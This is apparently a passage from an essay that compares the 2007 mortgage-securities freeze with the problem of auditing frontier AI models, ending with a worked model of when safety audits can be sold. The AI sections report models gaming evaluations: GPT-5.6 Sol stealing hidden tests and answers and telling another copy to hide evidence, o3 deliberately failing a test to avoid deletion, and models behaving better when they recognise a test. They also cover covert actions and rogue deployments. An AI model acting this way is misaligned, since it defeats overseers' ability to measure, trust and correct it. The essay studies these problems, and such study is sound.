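Investors' behaviour before the crisis fits this account well. Beltran and colleagues write that investors could have used commercial software called Intex to value the loans behind a CDO. Most relied instead on ratings or on standard statistical models of how likely bonds were to default together, neither of which valued the underlying securities. Closer analysis seemed to offer little benefit while house prices were rising and no subprime bond had been downgraded.

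On 10 July 2007, the rating agencies Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities. S&P now expected losses on subprime pools to reach as much as 11% to 14%, and losses of 4% to 8% were typically enough to wipe out a BBB tranche. Over the following weeks, S&P found such tranches in most CDOs. Investors now knew that many CDOs were bad, but not which ones. BNP Paribas suspended its funds within a month of the downgrades.

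*The Panic of 2007* (Gorton, 2008) likewise attributes the crisis to a loss of information about where the subprime risks lay and how large they were. *The Subprime Panic* (Gorton, 2008) adds that the complexity of the securities left some parties knowing less than others.

Haircuts in the repo market are further evidence. If lenders want to avoid investigating, they should respond to bad news by lending less against each bond, not just by charging more interest. Dang, Gorton and Holmström's review *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020) lists higher haircuts and extra collateral among the theory's main predictions. The haircuts Gorton and Metrick collected fit this prediction, rising far more steeply on subprime securities than on corporate bonds.

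The theory fits repo better than it fits CDO sales. In Dang and colleagues' model, the buyer can investigate the asset and the owner cannot. The reverse was true when a pension fund considered buying a CDO from Merrill Lynch.

### Losses without odds

Traders can still work out an average value when one side knows more than the other or when investigation is costly. The buyer of an unknown bond offers 66 because each kind is equally common. In August 2007, many traders did not know how common each kind was, so they could not work out an average.

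Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from those without. Ricardo Caballero and Arvind Krishnamurthy argue that people who face it prepare for the worst case and hoard safe assets. Each investor guards against being the one who suffers most, although they cannot all be. David Easley and Maureen O'Hara show how this uncertainty can stop trade. Suppose reasonable models put a bond's value anywhere from 40 to 80, and people trade only if every model shows a gain. They will buy only below 40 and sell only above 80, so no price suits both a buyer and a seller, even though everyone has the same information.

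The models failed. *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis* (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021) reports that before 2007, analysts predicted losses mainly from past relationships between mortgages, house prices and interest rates. While house prices were rising, 30% to 40% of subprime loans were repaid early each year, usually because the borrower refinanced. When prices fell, borrowers could no longer refinance, and analysts had almost no historical data to predict what they would do next. The statistical models for CDOs did no better. They depended on how closely correlated different bonds were, and Beltran and colleagues write that after the July downgrades, BBB subprime bonds were perfectly correlated.

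But Saleuddin and Jansson describe replacement models that analysts were using early in the crisis. These tracked how many borrowers went from one missed payment to two, then to three and into default. By late 2007 most participants could see that borrowers would not be refinancing for some time. Uncertainty of this kind therefore explains the first months of the freeze better than its later stages, when traders had workable forecasts but private mortgage securities still had hardly any buyers.

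### Owners who gain by waiting

Buyers may have been offering a fair price. *Fear of Fire Sales and the Credit Freeze* (Diamond and Rajan, 2009) describes a "seller's strike", in which a bank's owners refuse a fair price because they would bear the cost of the sale and the bank's creditors would get the benefit.

Suppose a bank owes 80 and its only asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 30, with equal chance. Everyone knows this, so a fair price is 65. If the bank sells at that price, it cannot repay the 80, and its shareholders get nothing. If it holds the asset, they have an even chance of keeping 20 after the debt is repaid, and limited liability means they owe nothing more if the asset turns out to be worth 30. Holding is therefore worth 10 to them on average. They won't sell for less than 90, which would repay the debt and leave them that 10, and buyers won't pay that much for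 an asset worth 65 on average.

The creditors would prefer the sale because they would receive 65 from it, against an average of 55 if the bank waits. If a patient buyer would pay 70 for the asset, a sale would leave the bank's shareholders and creditors 5 better off in total. But the shareholders make the decision, and they would still refuse.

In Diamond and Rajan's full model, trade can stop even when everyone knows what the asset will eventually pay. Suppose it will certainly pay 100 in two years, but there is a one-in-five chance that the bank's depositors will all want their 80 back next year, forcing a fire sale at 50. Investors who keep their cash could double their money in that fire sale, so today they will pay only about 83. The bank could sell most of the asset at 83 and have enough cash to be safe whatever happens, but its shareholders would be left with 4. If the bank doesn't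 sell, they have a four-in-five chance of 20, which is worth 16, so they won't sell for less than about 95.

Diamond and Rajan doubt three other explanations for the lack of sales. They doubt that fear could have kept buyers away for long, because low enough prices would have attracted new investors. They see no reason for banks to have been more optimistic about house prices than other experts. And they find it implausible that banks kept the assets to avoid reporting losses, since many banks had much more capital than regulators required and investors could see roughly what the banks held.

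The theory would explain why sales were so rare while banks were in danger of failing, but the best-documented sale goes against it. Diamond and Rajan's model predicts that the shareholders of a bank in danger will resist both selling assets and issuing new shares. Merrill Lynch was under severe strain in July 2008 when it sold its CDOs and issued new shares. Because Merrill lent the buyer, Lone Star, most of the price, it kept most of the possible loss while giving up the possible gain. A gambling shareholder would want the opposite. One sale a year into the crisis does not refute the theory, but Diamond and Rajan support it only with a model and reasoning about incentives, and do not test it against banks' actual decisions to sell.

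### Level 3 assets and the mark-to-market dispute

Banks could refuse low offers more easily if they did not have to record the same low values in their accounts. American rules required banks to report many securities at "fair value", roughly what they would fetch in an orderly sale. Laux and Leuz (2009), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, explain how a 2006 standard, FAS 157, sorted these assets by the evidence for their value:

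| Level | Evidence for the value | Owner's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted prices for the same asset in an active market | Little |
| 2 | A model that uses observable data, such as prices of similar assets | Some |
| 3 | A model that uses the owner's own assumptions, because no observable data exist | Considerable |

As trading dried up, banks moved assets into Level 3. By early 2008, large bank holding companies, which own deposit-taking banks, had made net transfers into Level 3 equal to more than 80% of the Level 3 assets they had held a year earlier. Citigroup alone moved $53 billion between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008.

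Many bankers and politicians blamed the crisis on marking to market, the practice of recording assets in accounts at their market prices. They feared a spiral in which a desperate bank sells cheaply, other banks have to record the same low price, their capital shrinks, and they have to sell as well. The rules could also discourage sales. A bank that records 1,000 bonds at 90 each and sells ten at 65 loses 250. But if it must then record the other 990 at 65, it reports a further loss of 24,750. It might therefore refuse 65 even if it thought the bonds were worth only 60.

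Laux and Leuz find little evidence of such a spiral. Under FAS 157, banks were to disregard prices from forced sales and could use models when markets were inactive. Banks did not have to report ordinary loans at fair value on their balance sheets, and they seldom valued mortgage securities directly at market prices. Laux and Leuz also doubt that investors would have been calmer if banks had shown the assets at their original cost.

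Congress ordered a study of the question in October 2008. The SEC, the American securities regulator, recommended keeping the fair-value rules and improving how companies applied them. According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), the study found that fair-value accounting did not appear to have played a meaningful role in the bank failures of 2008. A later review, *What the financial crisis teaches us*, reaches the same conclusion from the research since then.

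In April 2009, amid continued pressure for looser rules, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, made it easier to move assets into Level 3. Laux and Leuz say it did so largely for political reasons. The board also changed the rules for bonds that had fallen in value. If a bank did not intend to sell such a bond, and probably would not have to, it now had to deduct from its reported income only the part of the fall caused by expected missed payments. That gave banks another reason not to sell. These changes came 20 months after the freeze began, so they cannot have caused it. But Saleuddin and Jansson cite a finding by Ellul and colleagues that owners of mortgage securities sold less after an earlier relaxation of the fair-value rules.

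There is good evidence that banks were slow to mark down their assets. Merrill Lynch had valued its CDOs about 65% above the price they sold for a month later. At the end of 2008, Citigroup had $19 billion of unrealised losses on securities outside its trading accounts, but it had treated only $2.8 billion as lasting losses that reduced its income. Laux and Leuz also compared the loan losses implied by the accounts of the four largest bank holding companies with outside forecasts. Even the lowest outside forecast for each bank was at least 45% higher than the bank's own figure.

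Three studies that Laux and Leuz review found that investors valued a dollar of banks' Level 3 assets at 20 to 30 cents less than a dollar of Level 1 assets. The discount was smaller at banks that had a large audit firm, outside valuations or several financial experts on the audit committee. Investors may have thought that banks were exaggerating the assets' value, but they may also have feared a fire sale or distrusted the models. Share prices fell further relative to banks' recorded net assets after the government began supporting banks in October 2008, even though that support should have made fire sales less likely. Laux and Leuz therefore lean towards exaggeration by banks as the explanation.

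This evidence weakens Diamond and Rajan's argument that banks had little to gain from hiding losses that investors could already guess. Regulators calculated a bank's capital from its accounts, not its share price, so delaying a markdown could help the bank even if it fooled nobody. Diamond and Rajan concede in a footnote that regulators might have tolerated doubtful values so long as no sale exposed them, but they think this unlikely because the authorities were pressing banks to clean up their balance sheets. It is still unclear how many sales failed because banks wanted to delay markdowns, since a bank that was slow to record a loss may also have had no reasonable offer.

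### Were the low prices wrong?

If buyers bid close to what the securities were worth, the owners prevented the trades, and the seller's strike and delayed markdowns become more important explanations. If the bids were far too low, the problem was that buyers feared better-informed sellers, could not judge the risk or had no cash. Economists have debated whether the bids were too low mainly by studying the ABX, because many institutions used the index to value their own mortgage securities.

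Stanton and Wallace (2011), in *The Bear's Lair*, concluded that the AAA indices were badly mispriced during the crisis. They found that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could produce those prices, and that price changes were only weakly related to how well borrowers were repaying the underlying loans.

Saleuddin and Jansson reply that Stanton and Wallace's calculation assumed that every borrower who did not default would repay in full after one year. But subprime borrowers could no longer refinance, so loans stayed outstanding and defaults continued for years. Saleuddin and Jansson say that a simple model with more realistic assumptions comes close to the actual prices. They also tested monthly price changes from July 2007 to December 2013 and found that missed payments explained a substantial part of those changes, after accounting for how much protection the junior tranches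 still gave.

In hindsight, the AAA indices fell too far in early 2009, since some of the tranches behind them later repaid in full. But that recovery followed an enormous government rescue, and nobody could have counted on it at the time. Judging that a price was too low was risky even for professionals. In April 2008 the Bank of England estimated that the ABX overstated likely losses by more than 20%, but Laux and Leuz point out that the index was considerably lower in October 2009, after the worst of the crisis had passed.

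Saleuddin and Jansson's argument is more convincing, at least for the AAA indices, where their assumptions are closer to how subprime loans behaved. If a bank refused to sell similar bonds at prices in line with the index, the bonds were probably not worth much more than that. The same isn't true of CDOs. Beltran and colleagues cite an international survey in which market participants said that many complex securities were worth more if kept than if sold. Buyers who could not tell good CDOs from worthless ones had reason to bid below their average value.

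The ABX also continued to trade. Saleuddin and Jansson write that throughout the crisis, contracts on the AAA indices were much easier to trade than the bonds behind them. Bad news about subprime loans and a lack of reliable odds should have affected both alike. Hidden knowledge would mainly affect the bonds, because an owner could choose to sell its worst ones, but no seller could change the list of deals behind an index. Part of the difference may simply be that bond buyers had to pay the full price in cash at a time when lenders no longer accepted subprime securities as collateral.

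## Can auditors of frontier models check their own conclusions?

One explanation for the mortgage freeze assumes that a security's owner already knows what it is worth, and another assumes that a buyer can pay to find out. A developer that hires a safety auditor is also paying for an investigation, but the auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion however much it is paid, or may reach one and be unable to tell whether it is right.

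### What would prove an auditor wrong

Most experts learn from outcomes. A weather forecaster who often predicts a 30% chance of rain can count how many of those days were wet. Auditors can check their conclusions about common harms in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a model refuses 99% of requests to write malicious software, they can soon check that figure against records of real use.

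Auditors get almost no feedback on their judgments about rare catastrophes. If an auditor approves 50 models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will. If the risk were 0.1% per model, that chance would be about 95%. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish a good auditor from one who tolerates ten times as much risk. It would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per model was below 1%. Even that calculation treats every release as a repeat of the same experiment, although developers keep changing their models.

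Warnings are just as hard to check. If an auditor calls a model dangerous and the developer modifies it or cancels the release, nobody learns what the original model would have done, so nobody can tell whether the warning prevented a disaster or was needless.

Auditors therefore have to judge a conclusion by the evidence behind it. When a test result is worrying, researchers at Anthropic ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. Auditors have to ask the same questions about a reassuring result. The second is hard to answer because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

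### One test of GPT-5.6 Sol, three answers

Even measuring what a model can do has become difficult. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks, and 10% of week-long tasks, its 50% time horizon is eight hours, however long the model itself runs.

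METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists time-horizon estimates for models going back to 2019, and they have always been rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. An auditor can still use a range that wide.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's result depended on how it scored the cheating attempts. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

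| How METR scored a cheating attempt | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In working time, the estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

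When a model cheats on a task, scoring the result as a pass or a failure requires a guess about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Excluding the result avoids the guess but leaves the auditor with less evidence. METR could guard its tests better and run them again, but a capable model might find another way to cheat.

The scores also depend on whether auditors notice the cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a detector and checked it against examples staff identified by hand. The detector may still miss some cases, so UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. If METR missed any cheating by Sol, it counted those attempts as legitimate successes, and even the 11.3-hour estimate may be too high.

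A model can also make an estimate too low by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. According to a hidden note, developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then handed in a failing set.

METR can catch some of its own mistakes. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in the statistical model that had raised the estimates for recent AI models. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. METR could find this error by rechecking its analysis, but rechecking would not show which of the three estimates for Sol was closest to the true value, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

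METR said that it did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

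The conclusion is reasonable, since a model close to its rivals is unlikely to have an extraordinary ability that they all lack. But the developer supplied the scores, and an auditor who relies on the trend will miss the first model that departs sharply from it, which is the model an audit most needs to catch. Sol shows that an auditor whose main instrument has failed may still be willing to report a conclusion with weaker support.

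Other tests are running into similar limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who marked the designs found none of them useful. Such tasks are harder to cheat on by stealing an answer, because they have no single correct one. But a computer can't mark them, so the result depends on the markers' judgment.

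Developers have also had to fall back on judgment. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on the relevant benchmarks that they could no longer easily rule this out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher with the supporting software available then or soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software. An auditor could confirm that the survey took place and that Anthropic reported it accurately, but would find it much harder to confirm that the employees were right.

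### Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tested the same model for hidden aims but gave no formal assessment. It received early versions on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. But the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo gave no assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's aims without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the system card, Anthropic tells readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

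This is very close to a disclaimer of opinion. Anthropic had provided the model, but Apollo thought that good behaviour in its tests would be too little evidence to support an opinion.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims. A harmless model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves as well as a harmless one, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If a dangerous model always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10%, however many times the auditor repeats the test.

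Another outside tester of Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute, did report findings. It spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and found no sabotage. It also compared the model's ability to recognise tests with that of two earlier Claude models.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations, one of them real | 62% | 72% | 80% |
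| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Random guessing would pick the test from a pair half the time, so 80% is good but not perfect. The fall in the last row is more troubling, because Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at spotting a test when asked but less likely to mention one unprompted. Apollo, however, had often seen the model say it was being tested, perhaps because Apollo and the institute used different test scenarios.

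In the system card, the institute cautioned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, or only after some other trigger. The model might also behave differently in a test than in real use. These caveats cover most of the ways a dangerous model could pass. The institute could still report its result because it claimed only that it had found no sabotage in its own tests. Apollo's usual product, a formal assessment of a model's alignment, requires more than such a limited finding.

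METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and so would probably also detect something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. There was some basis for this concern, since OpenAI's incidents included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The argument is sound, but it means an auditor can't treat any test result as clearly good news.

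### How much does recognising a test change behaviour?

Evaluation awareness undermines an audit only if the model behaves differently because of it. Researchers have tested this by removing or adding signs of awareness and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

Apollo and OpenAI tested whether o3's awareness that it might be in a test affected how often it took covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that mattered to the task. o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the researchers could edit that reasoning. When they removed reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the rate moved in the expected direction both times, awareness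 probably caused at least part of the change.

An auditor who saw only the 13.2% would still have found plenty of covert action in o3, but would have put the rate at little more than half of what it was once the suspicion was gone. The experiment covers only one model, and editing a model's reasoning may affect its behaviour in other ways.

The method works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and newer models often don't. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested with an "activation verbalizer", a tool that translates the numerical activity inside a model into short English descriptions. Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then applied the tool just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations that test for bad behaviour. The tool described one conversation as looking like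 a simulated AI safety evaluation, which the model never mentioned in its reply.

Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of replies and spoken awareness in 0.8%. An auditor who only read the model's words would have missed most of it. Because one conversation contains many replies, the share of conversations affected was higher, with about 29% showing unspoken awareness at some point.

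Anthropic ran the tool on about 2,700 replies from real use inside the company and found test awareness in seven of them (about 0.3%). The rate was much higher in tests, which suggests that the tool detects something genuine. However, most of the real work was probably less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic notes that the model might also suspect a test in real situations with higher stakes.

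When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its tests, the model's behaviour changed modestly. It became more willing to help with harmful requests, but its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Weakening unrelated patterns had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. This is more reassuring than the o3 result if the intervention removed most of the awareness, but that is hard to confirm. Anthropic tried a second detection method and found it somewhat noisy and only weakly related to the verbalizer's results. There is no independent record of what the model recognised against which to check either method.

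A small experiment from November 2026 suggests a much larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the main comparison uses a single environment. If they hold up, results for one version of a model may be a poor guide to how much the next version adapts to a test.

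Models can also adjust to the person they are talking to. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, presented Claude models with 280 user identities, including film stars, invented members of the public and well-known AI researchers. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026) that the average effects were small. When the user was presented as a famous AI figure, for instance, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it said.

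The effects were larger for a few people. Confidence fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects. In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, most models also shifted for Askell, so the effect is not unique to Claude.

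Zhong and colleagues point out that many tests use invented names and companies, so auditors may miss how a model treats real people with power. Auditors are also often safety researchers, and if a model can work out who is testing it, perhaps from an email address, its behaviour may not be typical of what customers see. The researchers found nothing obviously harmful in how models changed their answers based on the user's identity. But the newest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned that identity in their reasoning, even when it affected their answers.

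Monitoring a model in use runs into the same difficulty. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let overseers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere catch a misbehaving AI agent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), they reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Auditors therefore have less reason to count on monitoring after release to correct a mistaken approval.

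### What deeper access restores

Apollo Research wants auditors to be able to do more than send a model questions and read its replies. In a joint proposal with AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, it asks for access to the model's unedited reasoning, the numerical activity inside it, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants auditors to be able to train the model further. And where a developer can suppress a model's awareness of testing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, outside auditors should be able to do the same. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment supports its case, because that experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

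More time would help too. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 partly because new experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic released the model in February. O'Brien argues that outside evaluators lack both the time and the access to test frontier models rigorously. A developer can fix a shortage of time by delaying a release or starting the audit earlier. So the disclaimer on Opus 4.6 shows only that Apollo could not answer the question well on that schedule, not that the question was unanswerable.

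Auditors can learn things from access to a company that its models alone would not reveal. For its pilot risk assessment in February and March 2026, METR received the raw reasoning of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used and monitored AI. It asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust to attempts to shut them down.

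An auditor can reach a substantive conclusion about risk without relying entirely on reading a model's intentions. An auditor who can't rule out a harmful motive may still find that monitoring and security would stop the model from acting on one. But the safeguards have to hold against that particular model, so the auditor still has to measure what it can do.

More access does not guarantee agreement on what the evidence means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Deeper access may therefore convince an auditor without giving customers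 or insurers much they can check for themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, replied that documents alone are of little use. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An engineer can explain why a test was dropped, for example, when no file records the reason.

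Chiodo also wants auditors to observe models when the models do not expect it. Sampling conversations from real use would avoid some of the artificiality of tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling cannot reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is strongest for catastrophes, because waiting for the first real example may be too late. Still, the two methods can partly correct each other. If a model behaves much better in tests than in similar real conversations, the auditor knows to distrust the tests. Steinhardt does not think researchers yet know how to deal with models that adapt to the user without showing it in their reasoning.

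### Which conclusions an auditor can check now

Many audit questions do not depend on what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching. O'Brien writes that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is much less central to security evaluations, which usually test whether outsiders can attack a system. Neither copying a model's files nor testing whether a thief could copy them requires the model's cooperation.

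Whether a developer followed its own policy is also a question of fact. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, for example, specialist teams were supposed to write a report on its capabilities, and a separate team to criticise it. Both documents then went to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy, who made the decision. An auditor can ask for the documents, compare the dates and interview the people involved. Anthropic had also committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, and an auditor can easily check whether such a report exists.

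| Question for the auditor | What could prove the answer wrong | How well an auditor can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| Do the security controls work? | A test team or a real attacker breaks in | Fairly well, although one failed attack does not rule out others |
| Did the developer follow its policy? | Records or staff contradict its account | Well, with access to both |
| Did it report its test results accurately? | Repeating the tests gives different results | Well, with the same model and test materials |
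| Can the model do a particular dangerous task? | After a "no", somebody gets it to do the task | A "yes" is easy to confirm, but a "no" is not |
| Would it misbehave if it thought nobody was watching? | It does so in real use and somebody notices | Poorly |
| Is the risk of catastrophe acceptably low? | A catastrophe, or a long run of near misses | Hardly at all |

Some of these checks have weaknesses. O'Brien notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have used new models to help debug the software that tests those same models. A misaligned model could, in principle, sabotage its own tests, and an auditor who repeated them with the same software would repeat the error. Rerunning a developer's tests is therefore a stronger check when the auditor has built the tools separately.

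The fourth question in the table is easier to answer when a model succeeds at a test than when it fails. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, the auditor has proof that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the auditor may have used poor instructions or weak supporting software. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of supporting tools as with the standard one. Auditors are therefore least able to verify the finding developers usually want, that a model can't do something dangerous.

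Banks had similar difficulty checking the assumptions behind their Level 3 assets. But borrowers' monthly payments kept providing evidence about those assumptions, even while hardly anybody was buying the securities. By 2011 the payments had largely shown what the securities were worth.

Some conclusions about AI capabilities are tested in a similar way. If customers get a released model to do something that an auditor said it couldn't, the auditor learns of the mistake within months. Conclusions about hidden aims or the chance of a catastrophe have no test like a monthly mortgage payment. Developers also replace their models quickly, whereas the mortgages behind a CDO stayed the same while evidence about them built up. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic followed Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, among others. By the time an auditor has a useful record of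 one model's behavior, the developer may already want an opinion on another.

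## Under what conditions would no audit be sold at any price?

No audit will be sold at any price when the most a developer will pay is less than the least an auditor will accept. Both amounts depend on how many dangerous models the auditor's tests catch, and auditors can barely measure this for the most serious risks. A simple example with invented numbers shows how poor the tests have to be before no fee suits both sides.

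### One audit, two kinds of test

Suppose everyone agrees that a new AI model has a 10% chance of being unsafe and that an unsafe model would do $1 billion of harm. Customers and insurers charge the developer for the harm they expect on average, through lower prices or higher premiums. For an unaudited model, that comes to $100 million.

The developer can hire an auditor, which publishes either a pass or a bad report. After a bad report, the developer has to repair, delay or abandon the model, which leaves it $200 million worse off than selling the model unaudited. An auditor that passes an unsafe model loses $100 million in damages and future business. The auditor's tests wrongly flag 5% of safe models. In this example the auditor has no working costs, so the lowest fee it would accept is its average loss from passing unsafe models.

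First, suppose the tests catch 90% of unsafe models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, and the auditor passes 10 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 safe models and wrongly flags the other 45. So 10 of the 865 models that pass are unsafe, and a pass cuts the perceived risk from 10% to about 1.2%. The charge falls from $100 million to about $11.6 million.

The developer has an 86.5% chance of getting that saving of $88.4 million, which is worth $76.5 million on average. The 13.5% chance of a bad report costs it $27 million on average, so it will pay up to $49.5 million for the audit. The auditor has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model and losing $100 million, so it needs a fee of at least $1 million. Both would accept any fee between $1 million and $49.5 million.

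The second column below repeats these steps for tests that catch only 20% of unsafe models.

| Step | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| Chance that a passed model is unsafe | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Charge to the developer after a pass | $11.6m | $85.6m |
| Average saving from passing | $76.5m | $13.5m |
| Average cost of bad reports | $27m | $13m |
| **Most the developer will pay** | **$49.5m** | **$0.5m** |
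| Chance that the auditor passes an unsafe model | 1% | 8% |
| **Least the auditor will accept** | **$1m** | **$8m** |

With the weaker tests, no fee is acceptable to both the developer and the auditor. Poor tests make the audit worth less to the developer and riskier for the auditor, so the gap between the most the developer would pay and the least the auditor would accept widens quickly. The two amounts are equal when the tests catch about 29% of unsafe models. Below about 19%, the developer would refuse even a free audit.

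### Why the developer must be able to act on a bad report

A developer that sold flagged models unchanged would save nothing on average from the audit. With the 90% tests, two-thirds of flagged models are unsafe, so customers would charge $667 million for one. The developer would have an 86.5% chance of passing and paying $11.6 million, and a 13.5% chance of being flagged and paying $667 million. These average $100 million, the same as the charge with no audit. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that this holds whenever outsiders can see which test a seller has chosen. Testing then leaves the average price unchanged, so the seller avoids any test that costs money.

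The audit is worth buying in the example only because the developer can repair or abandon a flagged model. Doing so costs $300 million, including the $100 million it would have paid anyway, far less than the $667 million customers would charge for a flagged model. With the 20% tests, only 31% of flagged models are unsafe, so customers would charge about $308 million, and acting on the report would save the developer only about $8 million.

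Developers are therefore likely to pay more for audits that look for problems they know how to fix. Engineers can usually close a security hole, but a developer that learns its model may have hidden aims might have no remedy except to withhold the model. It would then have less reason to buy an audit that looks for hidden aims.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes a single number in the example. "Nothing" means that the developer would refuse even a free audit.

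| Change | Developer pays up to (90% tests) | Auditor needs (90% tests) | Developer pays up to (20% tests) | Auditor needs (20% tests) | Lowest detection rate that allows a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $49.5m | $1m | $0.5m | $8m | 29% |
| A bad report costs $100m | $63m | $1m | $7m | $8m | 21% |
| A bad report costs $400m | $22.5m | $1m | Nothing | $8m | 54% |
| A wrong pass costs the auditor nothing | $49.5m | $0 | $0.5m | $0 | 19% |
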